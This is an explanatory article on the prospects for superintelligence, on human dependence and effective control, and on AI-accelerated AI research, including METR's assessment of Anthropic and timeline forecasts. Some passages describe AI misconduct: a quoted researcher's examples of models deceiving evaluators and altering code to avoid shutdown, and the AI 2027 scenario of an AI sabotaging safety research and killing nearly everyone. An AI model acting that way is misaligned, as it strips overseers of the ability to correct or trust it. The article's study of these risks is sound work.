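# Whether AI will become superintelligent, and what depending on it would mean for human sovereignty

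## What superintelligence, dependence and override mean

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical form of AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. No such system exists. Forecasters disagree about whether one will arrive within a few years, within decades or never, and about what would follow. One worry is that AI systems might act against people. Another is that people might come to rely on very capable AI for so much that they can no longer overrule it without serious harm, even where they keep the legal right to do so.

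The British mathematician I. J. Good raised both matters in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Under that condition, people would depend on the machine to learn how to control it.

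Most writers now follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines the term as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The word "virtually" makes this looser than Good's definition, because a machine could qualify even if it did not outclass people in a minor domain such as judging perfume.

### Human-level AI and the scale above it

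Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI at about the human level, but writers use the term loosely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several current meanings, including AI that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person, AI that matches experts at almost all remote work, and AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) think the concept is flawed because humans are not general either. They prefer to speak of machines that can learn to exceed people at anything important, so their objection to "AGI" is not a prediction that machines will remain less capable than people.

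In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use AGI to mean a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Their rough standard for ASI is far higher. An ASI would have to reliably outperform a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They fix the technology at 2010 because people can do more with better tools, so the standard would otherwise rise as technology improves. At the extreme, a group of people could match any machine by first building an ASI and then using it to solve the problem.

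Behind the yardstick stands a formal measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both co-authors of the DeepMind report. It scores an agent by its performance across all computable tasks, with more weight on simple ones:

score = Σ 2^(−K) × V

Here V is the agent's expected reward on a task, K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, and the sum runs over every task. Nobody can calculate the score, because no general procedure exists for finding K, and Genewein and colleagues use it only as a guide. Intelligence on this measure is a continuum, so "AGI" and "ASI" are thresholds that people choose, and a system could pass one without any noticeable change.

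Forecasters need milestones that people can recognise. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses a series of them, and three recur throughout the debate. The lowest of the three is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place it roughly at the point where a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. They thought it likely to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. The next is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. The third is artificial superintelligence (ASI). The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

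| Milestone | Range of work | Standard it must beat |
|---|---|---|
| SAR (Lifland and colleagues) | AI research | The best human researchers without AI |
| TED-AI (Lifland and colleagues) | Virtually all tasks | Top human experts |
| ASI (AI Futures Project) | Virtually all cognitive tasks | The best humans, by twice their lead over the median professional |
| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | Virtually all tasks | Large, well-coordinated groups of experts |

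*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which uses an earlier version of the same scale, measures this "twice" in doublings of skill. If the best surgeon is worth four ordinary surgeons, the gap between them is two doublings. An ASI would then be four doublings above the best surgeon, or worth sixteen of the best surgeons.

The order follows from the definitions. An AI that beats top experts at virtually everything will normally beat them at AI research too, whereas a SAR might still read images badly or give poor legal advice. The SAR test compares AI alone with humans alone, so a company could pass it while still doing far better with both together. Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI forecasting, proposes a different test, under which AI research is fully automated if the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. Its author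 warns that, for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast. The definition also matters for control, because as long as people still contribute a good deal to the work, some of them probably understand it well enough to notice when it goes wrong.

### Why uneven abilities make the threshold hard to date

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it with Claude, the company's AI model. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, but Claude then went beyond his command of the mathematics and, he said, "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Mint's *Two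 separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations from the Lean community certified it within a day. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the result, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Six days later Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, an instalment of his weekly newsletter on AI, called AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. The week after that, in *AI #197*, he wrote that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was intelligent but thought it had become less useful in many ways. Those are one heavy user's impressions, whereas Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), uses data from inside OpenAI and Google. He compares the data with projections based on the work of METR, a research nonprofit that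 measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long a human would need to do them. Naam finds that on real research work AI manages far shorter tasks than the projections imply, and that the gap grew between June and October 2026. His analysis includes little about Anthropic, which has not published equally detailed data.

Whether a system meets a threshold of "virtually all tasks" depends on its weakest abilities, so success in number theory is poor evidence about when those will catch up. Two people could agree on every measurement and still differ by years on when the threshold is met, because one would accept bad prose and trouble with messy projects as permitted exceptions and the other would not. Uneven abilities are less reason to think the SAR is far off, because that milestone covers a single field that relies heavily on coding and mathematics. A system could reach it while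 remaining clumsy at much else.

### Formal authority and effective control

The other terms concern people, and they apply even to ordinary software. A hospital might use an AI system to schedule its operations, beds and shifts. The hospital's board may legally switch the system off at any time, and this recognised right is its *formal authority*. But the clerks who used to draw up the schedules by hand have retired, nobody has replaced them, and the details they knew (which surgeon needs which theatre, which nurses have just come off nights) now exist only in the system. If the board switches it off, operations stop and patients suffer. The board has therefore lost *effective control*, the practical ability to override the system in time and without unacceptable harm.

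An *override* is any human decision to stop, correct or reverse what an AI system does. Stopping the system is drastic, but a ward manager who moves one nurse from Tuesday to Wednesday also overrides its schedule. She may keep making such changes for years after the hospital has lost the ability to manage without the system. Small corrections can therefore make the people running an institution feel more in control than they are.

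A hospital can rely on a system without reaching this point. It relies on the electricity grid, for example, but has generators that its engineers test every month. A tested way of carrying on without the system is a *fallback*, so a binder of paper forms that nobody has opened in ten years does not count. *Dependence* is reliance that people cannot withdraw without serious loss, because no working substitute is ready. The *cost of stopping* is what the hospital loses by switching the system off, given the substitutes it has. This might be a slow morning if staff practise scheduling by hand, or weeks of cancelled operations if they do not. A board can therefore lose effective control from one year to the next while keeping the same legal right. Control also depends on how soon a change is needed. If the hospital would need six months to train new schedulers, it can still influence next year's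 arrangements but has almost no say over next Monday's.

The scheduling system has no ambitions and would not resist the switch. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, and that much of the literature on "loss of control" never explains what control is. Official definitions now give some weight to how hard it would be to regain control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path" to regaining it. The 2026 edition, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), refers to cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The hospital would still fall outside that definition, at least as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* reads it, because that paper limits the term to catastrophic and existential risks.

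### What people mean by "losing control"

In November 2026 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote that he was very worried humanity might no longer be in control of its future within three to twelve months. A commentator who posts as j⧉nus asked whether people who say this mean something concrete, such as an AI that prevents humans from shutting it down, and raised the possibility that it had already happened three months ago. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that some people use the phrase as a euphemism for human extinction and others for something milder, like gradual disempowerment. Mowshowitz, who reprinted the exchange on 18 November, listed moments that people might be counting down to, including the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how things play out; a visible takeover by AI; and the death of everyone.

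Other warnings from those weeks described other outcomes. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who warned about AI systems that could overpower human civilisation in a conflict. The magazine adds that most people who worry about such risks expect them in a few years rather than a few months, and that many of their premises are disputed.

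Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found no common definition in policy documents either. The definition in a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers any system that operates beyond the scope its makers intended, which would include many ordinary faults. Stix and colleagues sort cases by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. Their scale runs from a "deviation" that people can easily contain, through damage that they can contain only with great difficulty, to permanent catastrophes such as human extinction. They leave out disempowerment because its nature is uncertain. That is defensible in a manual on emergencies, but it excludes the case in which people stop making decisions even though nothing dramatic has happened.

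Jan Kulveit and colleagues described that case in 2025 and called it *gradual disempowerment*. Their abstract, which Mowshowitz quotes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, argues that machines could replace people step by step in work, decision-making, art and even companionship, and that human influence would dwindle without any AI seeking power. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) likewise treats loss of control as a matter of degree that can build up through drift and dependency. The Center for Humane Technology's *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction* distinguishes two routes, one in which the AI resists intervention and one in which people passively give up oversight because of over-trust, complexity or competitive pressure. Others mix the two. In a 2026 Q&A from the Institute for Security and Technology, the researcher Mariami Tkeshelashvili says that loss of control today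 is a gradual erosion of human oversight, but she gives examples of resistance, such as models that deceive their evaluators and alter code to avoid shutdown.

Resistance to shutdown is a machine's behavior, loss of influence is a situation people end up in, and extinction is a possible result that neither of the other two guarantees. Evidence about each therefore has to be kept separate. A laboratory test in which a model evades its off switch does not show whether a hospital can still schedule by hand, and a study of fading skills among doctors does not show that extinction is more likely.

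### The chain of argument

The argument that superintelligence would cost people their sovereignty has four links:

1. ASI arrives.
2. People rely on it deeply.
3. Their reliance removes effective control.
4. That loss is a loss of sovereignty, meaning final authority over one's own affairs together with the ability to make it count.

Someone who gave each link a 70% chance, granted the links before it, would give the whole chain about 24%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a strong case for an early ASI is not enough to establish the conclusion. People also reject different links. Naam's data are relevant to the first link, or at least to its date. A hospital that rehearses its fallback is a small counterexample to the third. One might object to the fourth that a patient who follows her surgeon's advice has surrendered nothing. The obvious reply is that she can find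 another surgeon, while the argument is about people who have no alternative ready.

The chain is not the only way to reach its conclusion. A hostile ASI might take control from people who had never relied on it, and dependence could remove effective control before ASI arrives, or without it. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten, even if the most advanced systems never improved again. Lower costs don't by themselves create dependence, but they give every employer a reason to stop paying the people who can do the same work and who would have to take over if the AI were withdrawn.

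Switching off an ASI would mean a greater loss than switching off existing systems. A hospital that returns to paper gets slower and worse schedules, but a society that switched off an ASI would return to human work in nearly every field at once. By definition, even the best of that work would fall far short of what the society had grown used to.

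## How AI that does AI research could lead to superintelligence

AI companies now have a partial version of the process that Good imagined, in which machines design better machines. Their models do a growing share of the work that goes into the next models, though they cannot replace a research staff. This creates a *research feedback loop*, in which AI improves AI research, the research produces better AI, and that AI improves the research further. A weak loop would speed up progress only temporarily, while a strong one would make progress keep getting faster even if the company added no more people or chips.

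### What AI contributes and what people still contribute

An improvement to a language model usually starts as a hunch, for example that the model would learn more from its training text if the text came in a different order. Someone has to write the code, train one small model with the change and another without it, compare them, and judge whether the change would also help a much larger model. Most hunches fail this test. Those that pass go into the next big training run, which can occupy much of a company's hardware for weeks or longer.

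AI has made the most difference to the middle of this sequence. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. People still choose most of the questions, which takes what researchers call "research taste", a feel for which ideas deserve scarce computing time and which promising results are flukes. Models can practise this much less than they can practise coding, because a choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong, while code usually passes or fails its tests within minutes.

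Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is weak evidence about the loop in which AI builds better AI, because AI research involves more than writing code and a person may have specified what each piece of code should do. The company's R&D Automation Index is more direct evidence. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development on this measure, up from under 1% in February. However, a person still supervises that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

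Full automation would end AI research's dependence on human researchers, its slowest-growing ingredient. A company has to hire people one at a time, but it can run more AI researchers whenever it has more chips, and a better model upgrades all of them at once. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls research "automatable" once AI on its own can improve technology at least as much as human researchers can at the same cost. A company might still employ people then, because of regulation or habit. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses a more demanding milestone in *Automating AI Research* (2026). He estimates a 60% or higher chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved.

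*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "recursive improvement" only for cases where the gains of one cycle increase the capacity for further gains. A laboratory can therefore use a great deal of AI with little recursive improvement. For example, an AI system that makes a chatbot more polite has improved the product, but the next round of research will take just as long.

### A simple model of the loop

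Let S be the quality of a company's AI software, meaning how much capability it gets out of a given amount of hardware, and let C be all the research done so far. Suppose that

S = C^r

The exponent r is the number of times S doubles for each doubling of C. If r were 0.5, the company would have to quadruple its total research to make its software twice as good. If the hardware stays fixed and AI does all the research, the amount of research done each month is proportional to S. Better software then produces research faster, but each doubling of S also requires more research than the last.

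To double S, the company must multiply C by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Since S is now twice as high, the research also arrives twice as fast, and dividing the first figure by the second gives the ratio between one doubling time and the next:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes six months, the next four follow like this (in months):

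| r | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 59.3 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 24.1 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 16.9 |

At r = 0.7, progress continues but slows, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI's ability to find them. Above r = 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Five doublings take almost five years in the first row and less than a year and a half in the last row.

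Taken literally, the simple model implies growth to infinity by a definite date whenever r is above 1. The doubling times shrink by a constant factor, so their sum is finite, about 55 months at r = 1.2 and 20 months at r = 2. The model must fail before then. A fixed set of chips can perform only so many operations a second, so no software can draw unlimited capability from it, and r would presumably fall as the good ideas ran out. At r = 2, the twenty-first doubling would also have to happen in about four hours, but a company needs much longer than that to train a model and put it to work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time needed to go once around the loop the "generation time", and shows mathematically that growth cannot reach infinity unless that time rapidly approaches zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. The simple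 model is therefore useful only for the next few doublings.

### Whether the loop is strong enough

Estimating r requires the growth rates of software quality and research effort. The first is known roughly. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That means software quality doubled about nine and a half times, or once every nine months. The growth rate of research effort is much less certain. If total research effort doubled every year over that period, r is about 1.35, and if it doubled every six months, r is about 0.67. Neither assumption is absurd, but the first puts r above 1 and the second puts it below. Cunningham and colleagues list the pace of algorithmic progress inside the laboratories, and how research budgets are split between people, data and computing,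 among the biggest unknowns.

They approach the question through elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. The efficiency that algorithms have already reached affects the speed of further discovery by two routes. It may make new ideas harder to find, or easier. It also makes AI models more capable, and more capable models find new ideas faster. Progress accelerates by itself when the two routes together exceed 1:

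(efficiency → discovery) + (efficiency → capability) × (capability → discovery) > 1

In the simple model, which is a special case, the first term equals 1 − 1/r and the product equals 1, so the condition reduces to r > 1. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the term for the first route is well below 1, which is why steady progress there has needed an ever larger research effort. The same appears to be true of software in the historical studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite, so any self-sustaining acceleration has to come from the second route, through the AI.

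To measure the second route they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. By their reckoning, each additional point on the index must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. From what AI engineers report about their own work, they put the actual figure at about 9% since the launch of coding agents. In other words, research productivity doubles for every eight points on the index, when it would have to double for every five. The loop has about 60% of the strength it needs, which puts it on the same side of the line as r = 0.7. (The 60% is not itself an estimate of r, because they do not assume that research grows in proportion to software quality.)

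Cunningham and colleagues published this in September 2026 and called it a rough calculation based on very uncertain data. They thought the 9% had been rising and did not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress, but it cannot keep doing so alone. A company that keeps hiring people and buying chips could therefore come to progress twice as fast while still below the threshold.

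### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the most detailed outside look so far at a company using AI to improve its AI. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, took roughly 2.5 full-time employees and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. The passages that Mowshowitz reprints list what the team could see, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training runs, headcount, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. The team did not ask to try the unreleased models.

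Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR had expected diminishing returns and the need for ever more computing power to keep the overall pace down. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

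The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR estimates that the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress in one. The interval understates the uncertainty because it accounts for errors in each model's score but not for choices in the analysis. Brinsa reports that different assumptions about task difficulty produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

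With models from all developers included, METR gets a factor of only 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The first explanation would substantially weaken the headline claim. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case "twice as fast" would partly reflect a slow starting point.

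Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in the technical documentation for Haiku 5.5, a released model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, whose training ended between July and October. Their scores make a lasting change in pace more plausible. From the released models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos in the spring and then returned to its old pace.

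METR then asked what had caused the speedup. It was confident that training computation had not been growing faster than before, which rules out the most obvious rival explanation. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and one of the researchers it interviewed named hiring as probably the biggest factor. For October 2026 METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is 0.9 above normal, so AI's share gives

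1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

or about 1.7 times the old pace from AI alone. The ends of the confidence interval would give 1.4 and 2.4, and the figure for all developers would give 1.3. This is rough arithmetic. The 80% is a subjective guess about October, while the 1.9 describes a whole year in which AI's share was rising, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI.

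In informal Slack polls, those staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. In 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. The programmers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, but AI had made them take 19% longer, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Those tools were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is out of date, but the experiment still gives a reason to distrust people's sense of their own speed.

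### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* reports that some of the redactions covered estimates of how much training had accelerated, how much progress came from computing power, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and the analysis of several bottlenecks. An outsider would need much the same information to estimate r. METR says that readers must now rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

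Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. His reasons may be sincere, but the company had also given the public a lower estimate than the one it held in private. Its public risk report in August described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with a note that the true figure might well exceed it, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development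 amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. She thinks the company has already met both conditions, whereas Anthropic told prospective investors only that it "may imminently" do so. If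 the policy counted only the part due to AI, the estimate of 1.7 would fall slightly short.

### Whether computing power for experiments will hold the loop back

Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra says that if overall AI progress has doubled in speed, researchers must be improving software two to three times faster than before. AI capability depends on the computation used in training and on software that makes better use of it. Suppose each had been contributing one unit of progress a year. If training computation still contributes one unit, software has to contribute three to raise the total from two to four.

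Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. She assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, in the sense that

software progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, a twofold speedup in software then requires four times the labour, and a threefold speedup requires nine times. The required labour also grows with time, since faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra finally estimates that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, as if each had ten days to work for every day that passes. She remarks that this is close to the 12 times in the staff polls, though the match supports her estimate less than it would if the polls were better evidence.

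The main technical objection to the loop is that experiments need chips, and a cleverer model does not increase the supply of chips. Under her formula, more labour still speeds up software progress when the supply of chips is fixed, but with diminishing returns: ten times the labour makes progress about three times as fast, and a hundred times the labour makes it ten times as fast. Critics can reject this square-root relationship. If labour and experiments are strong complements, like drivers and lorries, a laboratory with ten times the ideas and the same chips will just have a longer queue of experiments. The AI researchers also run on chips, so the company has to divide its hardware between them and their experiments.

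The November assessment answers part of this objection. Anthropic's progress apparently accelerated a great deal even though its training computation grew no faster than before, so scarce chips have not yet cancelled the benefit of AI. METR also saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in training, experiments, algorithms or data over the next twelve months. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in its current view. The critics could also still be right. As AI makes ideas easier to produce, the experiments that test them become the scarcer input, and additional ideas become less valuable. A company could accelerate rapidly for a while and then be limited almost entirely by its hardware.

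Cunningham's objection about weak feedback also still applies, in a modified form. The assessment makes it hard to believe that the loop has no effect, but it does not show that the effect sustains itself. The staff polls, which colleagues answered by clicking on emoji, are weak evidence. Taken at face value, they hint that the loop is strengthening, because reported productivity doubled within a few months. That increase would clear the 15% threshold if the two models were less than about five index points apart.

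Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* raises a less technical doubt, which is that competition between companies or countries was probably the biggest driver of progress in 2025. METR's finding that other causes mattered in late 2025 fits this view, but METR's 80% guess implies that the balance has since shifted towards AI. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence on causes, so sceptics have little to examine.

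### Whether faster progress on benchmarks carries over to research

METR's assessment does not refute Ramez Naam's view that the length of real research tasks AI can complete has barely grown. Its main estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and METR warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it concentrates on answers that are easy to verify. Both could be right. Naam's data barely cover Anthropic, which may have pulled ahead, or models may be improving quickly at problems with a clear answer but barely improving at projects without one.

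The second possibility would weaken the loop where people still matter most. If people have to do a tenth of the work at their old pace, the work as a whole cannot go more than ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. Cotra's estimate of tenfold productivity therefore requires that AI has either taken over at least nine-tenths of the old work or made people faster at what remains. That is a strong claim about a company that counted Claude as leading about a quarter of its research in the summer. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

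Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks large language models are the wrong path to human-level intelligence, however much companies improve them. The November assessment doesn't directly address this, because it measures how fast Anthropic's models are improving, not where that improvement ends. If LeCun is right, a stronger loop would bring language models to their limit sooner. An AI that does research could also look for whatever method comes after language models, but that search would depend on research taste, the part of the job that people have handed over to AI the least.

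The loop could work without producing superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising an AI system against a benchmark, from the broad ones that most valuable work requires. Better algorithms may improve broad capabilities much less, for example because those capabilities depend on data that nobody has collected. A company could then have a Superhuman AI Researcher while ASI was still far off.

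## When forecasters expect superintelligence

Forecasts made in 2026 for the arrival of very capable AI range from early 2027 to the second half of the century. They differ partly because some forecasters survey experts, while others extend trends, simulate AI research or rely on their own judgement. Forecasters also predict different milestones, such as a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which is much narrower than superintelligence. When a forecast was made also matters, because METR's assessment of Anthropic led several well-known forecasters to shorten their timelines sharply within a fortnight.

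### Surveys and forecasting platforms

AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers. In late 2023 it questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and Katja Grace and colleagues reported the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Together, the researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, if science continued without major disruption. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the even-odds date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, yet the two answers are 69 years apart.

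A survey includes many people who never write about the subject, which guards against hearing only from enthusiasts. But the results depend heavily on wording, and knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at predicting when it will advance. The answers can also change quickly. AI Impacts had asked the question about tasks a year earlier and got 2060.

The Forecasting Research Institute includes "superforecasters", people with strong records on shorter-range questions, in its panels alongside experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports the results of its latest survey, conducted that April and May. The survey defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens,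 the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Because these dates leave out the chance that AGI does not arrive this century, an expert with the median views would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80%), and would expect the chance to reach 50% some time later.

On the website Metaculus, volunteers post predictions and can revise them at any time. On 26 July 2026, the median prediction for "weakly general AI" was August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters, and the median for the "first general AI system" was October 2032, based on about 1,900. Different criteria explain much of the gap. Software alone could meet the criteria for weakly general AI, which include playing an old video game, but the general system must also be able to assemble a complicated model car. Forecasts on a platform can change faster than survey results, and the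 platform's scoring rewards accuracy, but forecasters may wait years for the reward. Both sets of figures are older than METR's assessment.

### Extending a trend

Forecasters can also extrapolate a measure of AI ability that has risen steadily to estimate when it will reach a chosen level. Most people who do this use METR's chart of the length of tasks that AI can complete. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the chart had become an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors.

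The forecast date depends on how long a task AI can complete now, how fast that length grows and what length is required. Suppose that AI can take over research once it completes month-long tasks, about 10,000 working minutes, with 80% success. Naam calculates that projections from benchmarks put the current length at 33 times what OpenAI's internal data show. After adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, he puts the real figure at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. If the length doubles every four months from October 2026, it reaches a month in late 2029 starting from 16 minutes, or in spring 2028 starting from 33 times that, roughly nine hours. If performance on real work improves at half that speed, the 16-minute starting point leads to month-long tasks at the end of 2032. The starting point therefore matters less than the growth rate, which Naam disputes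 most strongly.

The length of task an AI can complete depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that when results are easy to check, AI can handle software tasks about 20 times as long as METR's estimate. For randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the length is a half to a third of METR's estimate. These figures imply a 40- to 60-fold difference between easily checked software work and ordinary work at an AI company. METR's tasks are also too short to measure the best models. The longest takes 30 hours, while Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates from other scores that Claude Mythos could do 40-hour tasks half the time.

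Whether forecasters have an acceleration to extrapolate can depend on the measure they choose. Epoch AI's *have ai capabilities accelerated* finds an acceleration on some measures around the time "reasoning" models appeared, which work through a problem at length before answering. But on a test called WeirdML V2, a single straight line fits the results best. That test gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and companies have not recently trained models for such conditions.

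### AI 2027 and the model that replaced its dates

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how superintelligence might arrive, with numerical forecasts. In the story, AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 and comes close to automating all coding a year later. China then steals the leading company's model, which intensifies the race, and AI that improves itself reaches superintelligence within about a year. The company finds signs that its AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company keeps racing, and AI controls almost everything by 2030 and kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and ends up with an AI that does what people want, partly through luck.

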